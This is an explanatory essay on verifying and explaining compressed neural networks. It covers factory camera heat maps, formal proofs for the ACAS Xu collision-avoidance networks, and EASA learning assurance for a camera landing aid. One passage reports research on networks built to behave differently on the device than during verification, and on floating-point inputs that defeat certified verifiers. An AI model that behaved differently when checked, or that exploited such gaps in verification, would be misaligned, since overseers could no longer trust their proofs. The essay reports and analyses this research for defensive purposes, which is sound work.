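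LIME itself may cause part of this, since it uses random samples and can give different maps for the same model. On the uncompressed MobileNetV2, the insertion area for LIME exceeded the deletion area by only 0.056, compared with 0.425 on VGG19. A method that explains the original model this poorly will probably not produce stable maps for the compressed one. A fair comparison should include two LIME runs on the same model to show how much of the difference comes from sampling. The Grad-CAM results don't have this sampling problem, and they also show a clear change for EfficientNet-B0.

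Rabbi and colleagues then ran deletion and insertion tests at each precision. In most cases, the heat maps remained about as faithful as before. For DenseNet161 with Grad-CAM, the difference between the insertion and deletion areas was 0.368 at full precision and 0.364 at 4 bits. Even EfficientNet-B0's Grad-CAM maps, which had changed considerably, did no worse than the originals. Explanations computed on the compressed model can therefore describe that model well even when they differ from those of the trained model. A quality engineer who wants to know why the camera rejected a part needs the explanation computed on the compressed model.

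The heat maps differed most on images that the full model classified correctly and the 8-bit model did not, where the average Grad-CAM correlations were negative, between −0.63 and −0.05. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because the two maps would explain opposite answers if each explained the class that its own model had chosen. Still, an engineer who used the workstation's heat map to investigate one of these errors would be examining the reasons for the full model's decision rather than the camera's.

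The study used only two small sets of images, pizza against steak and motorbikes against bicycles. It also quantised only the parameters, while many edge chips round the intermediate values too, so the deployed model could differ more from the original. Extreme compression can also make an explanation method's usual settings unsuitable. *Gradient-Based Interpretability Methods and Binarized Neural Networks* (2021) examines networks whose parameters take only two values. Their plain gradient maps resembled those of normal networks, but SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of many noisy copies of a picture, gave almost random maps at noise levels that worked for normal networks.

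### An acceptance test for the deployed model

These results suggest testing three things separately: whether the trained and deployed models make the same decisions, whether their heat maps agree, and whether the maps people will use are faithful to the deployed model. The following test uses a production camera, and its figures are illustrative. It includes 300 pictures of randomly selected rejected parts and another 100 of parts with scores close to the threshold.

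| Check | Procedure | Condition for passing |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Run the trained and deployed models on the same 400 unprocessed pictures, each with its own image preparation | No changes among the 300 random pictures and at most 5 among the other 100; an engineer examines every change |
| Agreement of maps | Where the decisions agree, compare the top 20% of each heat map. For methods with random sampling, also compare two runs on the deployed model | Overlap of at least 0.6 on 95% of the pictures |
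| Faithfulness | Run the deletion test on the camera itself, filling gaps with texture from sound parts, and compare each heat map with 20 random rankings | The heat map beats all 20 on at least 90% of the pictures |
| Physical change | Put a removable dark line and a chalk smudge on sound parts until the camera has rejected 40. Wipe off only the mark that the heat map highlights and run the part again | The camera accepts at least 36 |

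If the heat maps fail the agreement check, the project can continue, but engineers may not use the workstation's maps to explain the camera's decisions. They can use occlusion or CAM on the deployed model instead, provided these pass the faithfulness check. Failing the faithfulness check is more serious. The camera should then show the picture and the score without a heat map, because a misleading map can send the operator to look for the wrong fault.

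If none of 300 random pictures changes the decision, the true rate of changed decisions could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. On a line that rejects 72 parts an hour, that would mean a changed decision roughly every 80 minutes. If none of 3,000 pictures changes the decision, the upper bound falls to about 0.1%. The comparison needs no human judgement until a decision changes, so the supplier can run it on thousands of stored pictures for every new version of the model.

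## A neural network in place of an aircraft collision-avoidance table

Testing a factory camera on 3,000 pictures can show that changed decisions are rare, but it cannot rule them out. For one family of small neural networks, researchers have proved statements about every possible input within a given range. The networks come from work on ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft which way to turn when another aircraft, the intruder, gets too close. The networks were research prototypes. ACAS Xu flew on a NASA aircraft in 2014, two years before the first paper on the networks, and *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) still called the use of neural networks in certified safety-critical avionics unprecedented.

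### From two gigabytes to under three megabytes

The designers of ACAS Xu worked out its decisions in advance and stored them in a table. For each situation, the table holds a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict", which means the aircraft can carry on, and left or right turns at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. Seven quantities define a situation: the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

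The full table takes hundreds of gigabytes. Even after the designers reduced it to 120 million situations, its 600 million scores took more than 2 gigabytes. Modern hardware can hold that easily, but certifying a new aircraft computer is slow and expensive. To fit on older, already certified computers, the scores should take less than about 120 megabytes.

*Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Lopez and colleagues, 2016) describes a single network trained to reproduce the table. The network had seven inputs, five outputs and about 600,000 parameters. It took up 2.4 megabytes, a thousandth of the original table's size. The two best advisories in a situation often have nearly equal scores, so a tiny error can reverse their ranking. The training therefore penalised an error more heavily if it made the best advisory look worse or another advisory look better.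 This kept 90–94% of the table's turn advisories, compared with 72–74% for ordinary training.

The network's advisory differed from the table's in 2.02% of the situations the table covers, or about 2.4 million. Yet over 1.5 million simulated encounters, the rate of near mid-air collisions was 1.27 per 10,000 with the network and 1.55 with the table, perhaps because the network's output varies smoothly where the table jumps from one entry to the next. The network took 50 times as long as the table to compute, and with up to 30 intruders nearby, the aircraft may have to run it hundreds of times within one second.

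In 2018, Julian and colleagues replaced the table with 45 small neural networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until loss of vertical separation. The system selects the network for the current combination and gives it the other five quantities. This was slightly faster than looking up the table. After two corrections to the training data, the near-collision rate over 10 million simulated encounters was 1.45 per 10,000, against 1.47 for an updated table. The difference of about 20 events could easily be chance, so the two were about equally safe in simulation.

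Compressing the table into a network makes the system harder to maintain. An engineer can look up and correct one table entry without changing the rest, but changing one parameter in an early layer of the network can alter advisories anywhere, and nobody can predict where by reading its parameters.

### Checking every input in a region

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, point out that simulations cover only a finite number of encounters and so cannot guarantee how a network will behave. A guarantee starts with a precise property. One that researchers checked on the ACAS Xu networks is that if the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, "clear of conflict" must not get the best score. The lowest score is the best in these networks, so in symbols the property is:

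for all inputs with 1500 ≤ *ρ* ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ *θ* ≤ 0.06, *ψ* ≥ 3.10, *v*own ≥ 980 and *v*int ≥ 960,

*y*(clear) > min( *y*(weak left), *y*(weak right), *y*(strong left), *y*(strong right) )

Here *ρ* is the distance to the intruder in feet, *θ* is the direction of the intruder, and *ψ* is the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's. Both angles are in radians, and the two speeds are in feet per second. When *ψ* is *π*, its maximum, the intruder is flying in the opposite direction to the aircraft.

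A much smaller network shows how a proof can cover infinitely many inputs:

*y* = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁), with *x*₁ and *x*₂ between 0 and 1

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose *y* must never exceed 1.5. The quickest check tracks the range of each quantity. Since *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between −1 and 1, the first term lies between 0 and 1. The second term has the same range, so *y* is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the requirement, because it ignores the fact that the two terms cannot both be large at once.

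Splitting the problem into cases removes the error. If *x*₁ ≥ *x*₂, the second term is zero and *y* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, which is at most 1. If *x*₁ < *x*₂, the first term is zero and *y* = *x*₂ − *x*₁, which is also at most 1. So *y* never exceeds 1, and the requirement holds for every input. Had the requirement been *y* ≤ 0.9, the same analysis would have produced the counterexample *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0.

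Each of the 45 networks has 300 such units in six layers. If every unit doubles the number of cases, there are 2³⁰⁰ of them, or about 10⁹⁰. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, found a way to avoid most of these splits. Their algorithm, Reluplex, searches for a violation, in this case an input from the region for which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. It works as follows:

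1. Reluplex writes the network as linear equations, with one variable for the value that enters each ReLU and another for the value that leaves it.
2. It starts with trial values that may break some of the rules. Using the simplex method, a standard technique for linear problems, it first repairs values that lie outside their permitted range. Then it repairs ReLUs whose output does not match their input.
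3. If it has had to repair the same ReLU five times, it splits the problem into two cases, one with that ReLU's input positive and one with it negative.
4. Throughout the search, it narrows the range of each variable. Once the range shows that a ReLU's input can only be positive, or only negative, that ReLU needs no split.

If the search finds values that satisfy all the rules, those values are a counterexample. If every case ends in a contradiction, the property is proved. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs often settled all the others.

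They tested ten properties, most of them on only some of the networks, for a total of 171 combinations of property and network. Reluplex proved 130, refuted 36 and ran out of time on 5. The table shows seven of the ten properties. The other three each concerned one network, and Reluplex proved them in 5 to 28 hours.

| Property | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear" stays at or below 1,500 | 45 | Proved for 41, unfinished for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
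| 2. Same situation: "clear" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, refuted for 35 | 23 hours |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: "clear" is not the best | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
| 4. Intruder ahead and moving away more slowly than the aircraft: "clear" is not the best | 42 | Proved for all | 3.5 hours |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear" is the best | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
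| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | Unfinished | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | Refuted | 11 hours |

The counterexample to property 8 confirmed a disagreement between the network and the original table that had already appeared in simulation, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. They judged the 35 failures of property 2 acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. This bias explains why a network might not rank "clear of conflict" first after a turn advisory, but it explains less well why a network would rank it last when the intruder is more than ten miles away and hardly moving.

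### What a proof adds to the records

Each Reluplex result connects a written requirement, a formal property and one particular model file. Ordinary testing does not provide that link, since a simulation of a million encounters yields a collision rate for the system as a whole. A useful record would also contain the version and settings of the verification tool, and the reasons for accepting any failure, such as the one on property 2. Without those reasons, a later reader would see 35 refuted requirements and no sign that anyone had dealt with them.

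The record also shows which results an update invalidates. Retraining the network that failed property 8 replaces its parameters, so someone has to verify properties 1 to 4 on that network again. The results for the other 44 networks remain valid because their files have not changed. Retraining the single network of 2016 would have invalidated every result.

Anyone can check a counterexample by feeding it into the network and looking at the scores, but a reviewer has to trust the tool when it reports that no violation exists. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) lists at least one wrong result or missing counterexample for eight of the thirteen competing tools. Most of these cases came from one new tool that had a bug in how it wrote out counterexamples, but an established tool had 94 and the winner had one. The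 organisers hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, a cautious project could run two unrelated tools on each property.

### Missing properties

A network can satisfy every property on the list and still be unsafe, because the list may leave out something important. Property 3 covers two aircraft approaching head-on, at most 1,800 feet apart and closing at roughly 1,940 feet per second or more, so they would meet in less than a second. Even a strong turn would move the aircraft only about 20 feet sideways in that time. The proof is useful because it rules out an absurd advisory, but it does not show that the aircraft would miss each other.

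To show that, an analysis has to follow the whole loop, in which the advisory changes the aircraft's path and the new path changes the next inputs. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) object that most verification work on these networks has examined them outside this loop. They conclude that the compressed system is unsafe.

The software around the network can also undo a proven property. Because its sensors are imperfect, ACAS Xu considers several possible positions of the intruder and averages the scores, weighted by likelihood. Suppose that the intruder is equally likely to be slightly left or slightly right of straight ahead, and that the scores are as follows (the numbers are invented):

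| Intruder's position | Clear of conflict | Turn left | Turn right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly left | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| Slightly right | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Average | 2 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

"Clear of conflict" is not the best advisory in either position, so property 3 holds for both. But it has the lowest average score, so the aircraft would fly straight on. The proof does not rule out such scores, though it is an open question whether the real networks ever produce them. Engineers would have to state and prove the property for the averaged scores instead.

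### Larger networks and newer tools

Verification takes longer as the region of inputs grows. Katz and colleagues checked that small changes to one particular input would not alter the advisory. The check took 6 seconds when each quantity could change by up to 0.01, and four hours when the limit was 0.1.

Tools have improved a great deal since then. In the 2026 competition, the organisers allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 ACAS Xu problems, whereas Reluplex had needed 11 minutes on average for property 3 and more than two days for property 6. The number of teams rose from 8 in 2025, as reported in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), to 11 in 2026. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It computes bounds on ranges, as in the small example but much tighter, splits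 problems into cases, and runs on a graphics processor. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its developers created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and it is not among the tools with wrong results.

An ACAS Xu network has only about 13,000 parameters, while the competition now includes an image network with 138 million. The tools still cannot finish many problems. On six image networks designed to be easier to verify, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 5% of 60,000 problems within 1,000 seconds each, and on the worst network it failed to settle 14%. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the Reluplex approach to convolutional networks.

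For images, though, the larger obstacle is stating the property to be proved. ACAS Xu's inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so an engineer can describe a head-on approach with five ranges, but nobody can describe a scratch on a metal part as a range for each pixel. Most of the competition's image problems are therefore only about whether the network's answer for one stored picture stays the same when every pixel changes slightly. A factory could prove this for thousands of its pictures and still have no guarantee about the network's answer for the next part on the line.

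### The arithmetic on the device

Most proofs treat the network's numbers as exact real numbers, but a computer rounds after every operation. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format cannot represent 100,000,001. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Two chips that do the same operations in different orders can therefore get different scores from the same model file.

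In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used floating-point error to defeat a verifier on networks that classify small pictures. They adjusted a picture's brightness until the verifier could only just certify that no permitted change would alter the network's answer. They then took the permitted change that came closest to altering it and added random variations of at most 0.0000002 per pixel. This produced pictures that the network misclassified, although the verifier had certified that no such pictures existed. They had to find different pictures for each way of computing the network on a processor or graphics card.

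Such inputs can be found by searching but are otherwise extremely rare, so a drone would be unlikely to meet one by accident. Still, a safety case that claims a property holds "for every input" is wrong if a single exception exists. Katz and colleagues acknowledge a related problem in their own tool, Reluplex. It computes with rounded numbers and regularly checks that the accumulated error is small, but it does not guarantee correct answers.

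A dishonest supplier could make the exceptions common. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and behave differently on the device than in the proof. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. The 2026 competition deals with a milder form of the problem by checking every counterexample on one fixed version of the software that runs the networks. Ladner and colleagues concede that this makes borderline results reproducible but cannot make them valid on other systems.

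Quantisation causes larger differences than floating-point rounding. In the small example, suppose the converter stores the first weight as 1.004 instead of 1, so the first term becomes ReLU(1.004*x*₁ − *x*₂). The input *x*₁ = 1, *x*₂ = 0 then gives 1.004. A proof that *y* ≤ 1 therefore fails for the deployed model, but *y* ≤ 1.5 still holds by a wide margin. An engineer can apply the same idea to property 3 by proving that some turn beats "clear of conflict" by a margin, and separately proving that conversion and rounding cannot shift the scores enough to close that margin. Comparing the two models on test inputs would not be enough, because it would cover only a sample of inputs, and the proof was meant to replace sampling.

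The alternative is to verify the quantised model directly. Jia and Rinard recommend quantised networks as one way out because whole-number arithmetic has no floating-point error, but there is little evidence of how well this works in practice. *MUC-G4* (2025) proposes an incremental method for verifying a compressed network, so that a project need not start again after each compression, and uses the ACAS Xu networks as one of its test cases. The closest match among the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe is a set of three traffic-sign networks built around parameters of +1 or −1. Two of them also contain some real-valued parameters. The third has none, but it recognised just 81.5% of German signs, compared with 95–96% for the others, which also used larger images. These benchmarks offer little guidance to an edge developer with an 8-bit model. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification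 Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the floating-point side of the problem, so research on the gap continues.

### Who still needs an explanation

A proof can be better than an explanation for the people who develop and approve a network. It is derived from the network's parameters and covers a whole region of inputs, whereas a heat map covers one image and may misrepresent the model. A proof also does not require the network to be interpretable. Property 3 can be proved for an ACAS Xu network even though nobody understands its 13,000 parameters.

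A developer cannot learn how to repair a network from a list of proved properties. The counterexample to property 8 gives the exact distance, angles and speeds at which the network goes wrong, but does not show what in the training caused the error. Julian and colleagues traced an earlier weakness in the networks by plotting their scores against the table's. The plots showed a narrow band of situations in which the table abruptly penalised "clear of conflict". The network could not reproduce such a jump, so they removed the penalty from the training data and added it back to the network's output.

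A remote pilot who sees "turn left, 3 degrees per second" has only a moment to decide whether to trust it. A map showing the intruder's position and course would help. A proof that the network satisfies property 3 would not help with that decision or give the pilot any control of the aircraft, although a designer could use the proved regions in a runtime monitor that switches to a fallback outside them.

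A proof can help an investigator narrow the search for what caused an advisory in a recorded encounter. If the log records an intruder inside the region of property 3 and an advisory of "clear of conflict", the proved network, computed exactly and used on its own, could not have produced that advisory. The investigator can then look for a wrong model file, a rounding error, a faulty verifier or a fault in the surrounding software, including the averaging of scores. If the inputs lie outside every proved region, the proofs don't help, and the investigator has to replay the encounter on the deployed model.

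## A camera-based landing aid and Europe's aviation requirements

A runway in a camera image, like a scratch on a metal part, is hard to define mathematically, so proofs like those for the ACAS Xu networks offer little help. For systems that rely on camera images, EASA has proposed a different kind of evidence called learning assurance, a controlled process for producing a network, with records that link every step from the requirements to the device. EASA developed the process with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight-control software, using a landing aid that finds the runway with a camera.

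The two organisations ran two joint projects. According to *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), the landing project lasted ten months and ended in March 2020. A follow-up from July 2020 to May 2021 switched to a camera that detects other aircraft and took up matters the landing project had left open, such as running networks on aircraft hardware, providing explanations, and recognising inputs unlike the training data. Both projects studied methods, and the follow-up report's disclaimer rules out any expectation of future certification, so the report is not evidence that a particular landing aid is safe enough to use.

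### From the camera to the display

The landing aid's camera photographs the view ahead, and ordinary software scales the picture and adjusts its brightness. A convolutional network then estimates how likely the picture is to contain a runway and where the runway's four corners are. A filter combines these estimates across successive pictures, and a runtime monitor checks for signs that the result is unreliable. The display shows the pilot the runway's outline.

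Suppose the network receives ten pictures a second, each 1,000 pixels wide and covering 30 degrees, so each pixel covers about 0.03 degrees. These figures and those given below for the landing aid are illustrative.

If the filter takes the median of the last five estimates, a single wrong one has no effect. If 1% of estimates were wrong and the errors were independent, at least three of the five would be wrong only about once in 100,000 cases. But a low sun can dazzle the camera for two seconds and spoil twenty pictures in a row, which makes the median wrong too. A safety assessment that treats the errors as independent would greatly overstate the landing aid's reliability.

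The sun's position therefore belongs in the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which the system is designed to work. EASA distinguishes the conditions for the whole system from those for its learned component. The component's list is usually more detailed and includes sensor properties such as brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. The component's ranges may be narrower than the system's, and one range may depend on another. For example, the sun's minimum height above the horizon could be 5 degrees when the sun is behind the aircraft, but 15 degrees when it is ahead.

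### One requirement, from specification to aircraft

Developers of ordinary aviation software follow a V-shaped process. They refine the requirements on the way down to the code, then test ever larger parts of the system on the way up. The landing project added a second V to form a W. Developers build and check the trained model in the first V and the deployed model in the second.

Suppose the landing aid must give the direction of each runway corner to within 0.1 degrees in at least 99% of pictures taken between 3,000 and 500 metres from the runway. At 1,000 metres, 0.1 degrees is a sideways error of about 1.7 metres. The table shows what happens to this requirement at each step and which record keeps it traceable.

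| Step | The corner requirement | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 0.1 degrees becomes 3 pixels | The numbered requirement, the system requirement above it, and the ODD |
| Data | Annotators mark the corners to within 1 pixel | Versions of the datasets, with links to the original flights and every processing step |
| Training | The training penalises distance from the marked corners | Settings, software, starting values, training curves and the resulting file |
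| Verification of the trained model | At most 2.5 pixels of error in 99% of pictures | Test report naming the model and the test set |
| Conversion | At most 0.5 pixels of additional error | List of changes to the model, the tools used and the permitted tolerance |
| Verification of the deployed model | At most 3 pixels of error in 99% of pictures | Test report for the deployed file, with every difference from the trained model explained |
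| Integration | At most 0.1 degrees of error on the display | Test results with the versions of the camera, computer and software |

The data step takes the most care. EASA expects the developer to trace each dataset back to its source, through every intermediate version, and to show that every operation is reproducible. The developer also has to show that the data cover the ODD. One method divides the range of each parameter into intervals and counts the pictures in every combination. With five parameters, such as distance, sideways position, height, sun angle and visibility, and ten intervals each, there are 100,000 combinations. When assessing the trained model's performance, EASA asks for coverage of all *pairs* of parameters, which is only 1,000 combinations. This is much easier to achieve, but it can miss a problem that arises only when three conditions coincide.

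Such counts also leave out anything that nobody has defined as a parameter. EASA observes that it is impossible to list every possible background in a set of images. One method from the landing project is a program that estimates the probability that a dataset comes from the intended conditions. The program must give suitable datasets a high probability and unsuitable ones a low probability, and developers can check both without annotating any images.

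The developer uses separate data for training, choosing between models and the final test. In safety-related applications, EASA wants the test set to share no data points with the other two sets. This rule is not enough for video, because a picture taken a tenth of a second after a training picture is a different data point but looks almost the same. Putting all the pictures from one approach in the same set is safer, and reserving some runways for the test is safer still.

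EASA's requirements for training are mostly about keeping good records, but it also asks for evidence that the training process is reproducible. Rounding alone can make a repeat run produce slightly different parameters, so developers should record whether a repeat run must produce an identical file or only an equally accurate model. EASA does not currently accept models that continue to learn in service, because their records would no longer match the model in use.

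### How much a test set can prove

Before the final test, EASA asks for a generalisation bound, a limit on how much worse the model could do in operation than in development. Its guidance gives a classical formula in which *n* is the number of training pictures, *d* measures how flexible the type of model is, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong:

gap < √( [ *d* × ln(2*n*/*d*) + ln(1/δ) ] / *n* )

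With a million training pictures, a *d* of one million and δ = 0.001, the gap could be as large as 0.83. Under this formula, a model with no errors in training could be wrong up to 83% of the time in operation. Reducing this bound to 0.01 would take about 124 billion pictures. EASA concedes that such bounds are often too loose for large networks, and suggests deriving one from a large test set instead.

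For a finished model and *n* independent test pictures, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives

true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √( ln(1/δ) / (2*n*) )

With 100,000 pictures and the same δ, the added term is 0.6 percentage points. If the landing aid misses a corner by more than 3 pixels in 0.4% of the test pictures, the developer can only just claim to meet the 1% limit. But if those pictures come from only 200 approaches, they are far from independent. In the worst case, the landing aid either succeeds on every picture from an approach or fails on every one. The test set is then equivalent to only 200 independent pictures, and the added term rises to 13 percentage points. The test report should therefore record the number of approaches and runways as well as the number of pictures.

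Good average performance on the test set is not enough for approval either. EASA also asks for tests with inputs slightly disturbed by, for example, sensor noise, with adverse conditions such as snow and fog, with pictures from outside the ODD, and with inputs designed to mislead the model. EASA considers formal methods promising here but limited, for now, to the neighbourhood of individual inputs.

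### Conversion and integration

The first step in converting the trained model is to freeze it. Freezing fixes the parameters and removes everything needed only for training, including the operations that compute the derivatives some heat maps use.

Quantisation can violate the corner requirement. Suppose the network expresses each coordinate as a fraction of the picture's width, and the converter stores that output in 8 bits. If the picture is 1,000 pixels wide, each of the 255 steps covers 3.9 pixels. Rounding alone can then shift a corner by almost 2 pixels, but the conversion was allowed to add only 0.5 pixels of error. Storing the output in 16 bits reduces the rounding error to less than 0.01 pixels.

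Storing the coordinates in 16 bits is now a requirement, although it does not follow from the original request for 0.1 degrees. EASA calls this a derived requirement and wants evidence that the developer has validated it and passed it to the people who assess the system's safety. Otherwise, an engineer who later needs to save memory may see no reason for the 16 bits and use fewer.

EASA's guidance is not entirely clear on quantisation. It lists quantisation among the changes that may affect a model's behaviour, which the developer has to assess as part of the learning process. But it also permits the choice of a fixed-point number format during implementation, provided this does not affect behaviour, and developers often quantise a model by converting it from floating-point to fixed-point numbers. The sensible reading is that the measured effect on behaviour determines which provision applies,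 so the project needs the 0.5-pixel tolerance before the conversion.

The developer then repeats the tests on the deployed model. If some tests run on a different computer, the developer has to assess how that computer differs from the one in the aircraft. For hardware, EASA expects its existing guidance to cover several kinds of chip, but says that graphics processors need their own guidance because their interference effects are complex and their timing is unpredictable.

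Some errors appear only when the network is connected to the rest of the system. If the display lags the camera by 0.1 seconds while the aircraft turns at 5 degrees per second, the outline is 0.5 degrees away from the runway. That is five times the permitted error, even if the network found every corner perfectly. EASA therefore asks for tests of the learned component on its intended computer, and also with the actual sensors and representative connections to the rest of the system.

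### Tracing an error back

Suppose a pilot reports that the outline appeared to the left of the runway for two seconds, when the aircraft was about 1,000 metres away. An investigator retrieves the recorded pictures, the reported corners, the monitor's status and the fingerprint of the model file. Replaying the pictures on the deployed model reproduces the 20-pixel error in the corners, so the filter and the display did not cause it. The trained model makes the same error before conversion, which rules out conversion as the cause.

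The runway was wet, the sun was low and ahead of the aircraft, and mist had reduced visibility. The investigator checks the dataset record and finds training pictures for every pair of these conditions but none for all three together, although the ODD permits the combination. The gap suggests a cause but doesn't prove it, because the network may have reacted to something else in the pictures. The company can test this by collecting new pictures under the same three conditions and running the deployed model on them.

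If the model fails on many of those pictures, the company could exclude the combination from the ODD until it has trained a new model. The links between the records show what else has to change. If the ODD is narrowed, the runtime monitor and the pilot's handbook need updating. Retraining invalidates the test results for both the trained and the deployed model. If the company used the old test pictures to guide the repair, it would also need new ones.

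The links between requirements, data and model versions make all this possible, but nobody can tell from the parameters how a wet surface and a low sun led the model to misplace a runway corner.

### Explanations for engineers and investigators

EASA separates "operational" explainability, for the people who use a system, from "development & post-ops" explainability, for those who develop, certify or investigate it. Learning assurance comes before both, because EASA considers explanations impractical without confidence that the system performs as intended.

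EASA sets nine objectives for developers and investigators. Under the first three, the applicant (the company seeking approval) is asked to list everyone other than the end users who needs an explanation, establish what each needs, and document suitable methods. A method may explain the whole model, for example by generating the pictures that most strongly activate parts of the network, or a single output, for example with a heat map. The explanations should at least help strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, find remaining bias and show that there is no unintended behaviour. A heat map that highlights a road beside the airfield would be a useful warning, provided it passes faithfulness tests like those for the factory camera.

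Another five objectives concern confidence and monitoring:

- The system has to indicate how confident it is in its output.
- It has to check that its inputs stay within the ODD, in both range and distribution.
- It has to check that its outputs stay within the expected performance limits.
- It has to check that its confidence stays at the specified level.
- The results of these checks have to go into the recorded data.

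These objectives make the landing aid more observable, but a low-confidence signal does not explain the problem. The signal's reliability also depends on its calibration. If the network gives 1,000 pictures a runway likelihood of 0.98, about 980 should contain a runway. Developers have to check this on the deployed model because rounding can change the likelihoods as well as the corners.

The ninth objective is to record enough data to explain the system's behaviour afterwards. EASA describes three uses for this data: the aircraft's operator monitors whether people use the system safely, the applicant looks for drift and other deviations in service, and safety investigators reconstruct accidents and serious incidents. Only the investigators' use requires a crash-protected recorder. The landing aid may send its data to a separate recorder.

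Recording the input pictures takes the most storage. An uncompressed colour picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels takes 3 megabytes, so ten a second for a five-minute approach would take 9 gigabytes. Ordinary video compression would save most of that space but alter the pixels, so a replay might give different corners. The landing aid could store compressed video throughout and keep the exact pictures for several seconds around each warning. It would still lose the exact pictures for errors the monitor did not detect, such as a wrong outline given high confidence, unless the pilot also had a button to save the last minute of them.

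### What a pilot could use on final approach

A light aircraft flying at 70 knots covers 36 metres a second, so it reaches the runway about 83 seconds after passing the 3,000-metre point and 28 seconds after passing the 1,000-metre point. During that time the pilot has to watch the runway, the speed and the other traffic. A heat map would distract the pilot from all three, and a displayed confidence of 0.87 would leave the pilot to decide whether that is high enough.

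EASA proposes five attributes for operational explanations: they should be understandable, relevant, suitably detailed, timely and valid. Relevance means that the pilot can use the explanation to judge whether the system's decision or action is appropriate. For timing, EASA includes what it calls latent explainability, the knowledge that a pilot gains in training and later uses to interpret the system. It also accepts that in a time-critical situation an explanation may be of no benefit until afterwards. Applied to the landing aid, this suggests the following:

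| Time | Information for the pilot | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Conditions in which the aid tends to lose the runway, and what each warning means | To anticipate errors and know the response |
| 3,000 to 1,000 metres, about 55 seconds | The outline drawn over the live camera picture, with the selected runway's number | To compare the outline with the runway outside |
| The last 1,000 metres, about 28 seconds | The outline, or a single warning such as "Runway guidance lost" | To continue by eye or abandon the landing |
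| After landing | A replay with the reason for any warning, on request | To report a fault and learn the aid's limits |

The outline shows the pilot what the aid has identified as the runway, but not how the network found the corners. The pilot can check the outline with a glance through the windscreen. The warning is also brief, because the pilot has already learned how to respond. EASA asks that the user's training include such procedures, and that users be told about unsafe operating conditions early enough to act.

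How much EASA would require depends on the role of the landing aid, even if the network stays the same. EASA's guidance sorts systems into levels by how they share work with people. Level 1A covers aids that leave the user's work essentially unchanged, such as an improved indication of nearby aircraft. These need no explanations beyond those in existing display rules. An aid that only draws the runway would seem to belong at this level. If it also recommended abandoning the landing, it would probably move to Level 1B, where explanations must support the pilot's decision. EASA places an assistant that automatically configures the aircraft for landing at Level 2A, where the pilot also needs feedback on the system's decisions and actions.

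EASA asks the applicant to ensure that each explanation is valid but, unlike for most of its other objectives for operational explanations, suggests no way to do so. For the landing aid, testers could block the camera, simulate glare and feed in pictures without a runway, and check that each warning gives the right cause. If the aid warns of glare, removing the glare should restore the outline.

### Explanations and over-reliance

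Even a valid explanation can lead a pilot to rely on the system too much. EASA treats explanations as one of several influences on trust, alongside experience, predictability and reliability. It notes, rightly, that an explanation of a malfunction will not increase trust. It also says that a user who trusts the system may accept less detail, while a distrustful user may ask for more. This is more doubtful, because a landing aid that adjusted its display accordingly would show the least detail to the pilot most likely to follow a wrong outline.

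In experiments reported in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's answer, whether or not it was correct. Bansal, Wu and colleagues asked people to judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from a system about as accurate as they were. The system's help improved their performance, but adding explanations did not improve it further.

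*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), by Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, reports five studies in which a total of 731 participants solved mazes with the help of a simulated AI system that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard to solve unaided and the explanation made the answer easy to check. The landing aid's outline is easy to check in clear weather, but in mist, when the pilot would most like to have the aid, it becomes hard to check and the risk of over-reliance grows. This is a good reason to base the visibility limit in the ODD on what the pilot can see as well as what the network can detect.

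Designers can also make people think before they accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such designs in *To Trust or to Think*, including one in which people made their own decision before seeing the system's. The designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing an explanation, but people rated the most effective ones least favourably. A forced delay would be dangerous close to the ground, so a cockpit procedure might instead have the pilot identify the runway by eye before switching on the outline.

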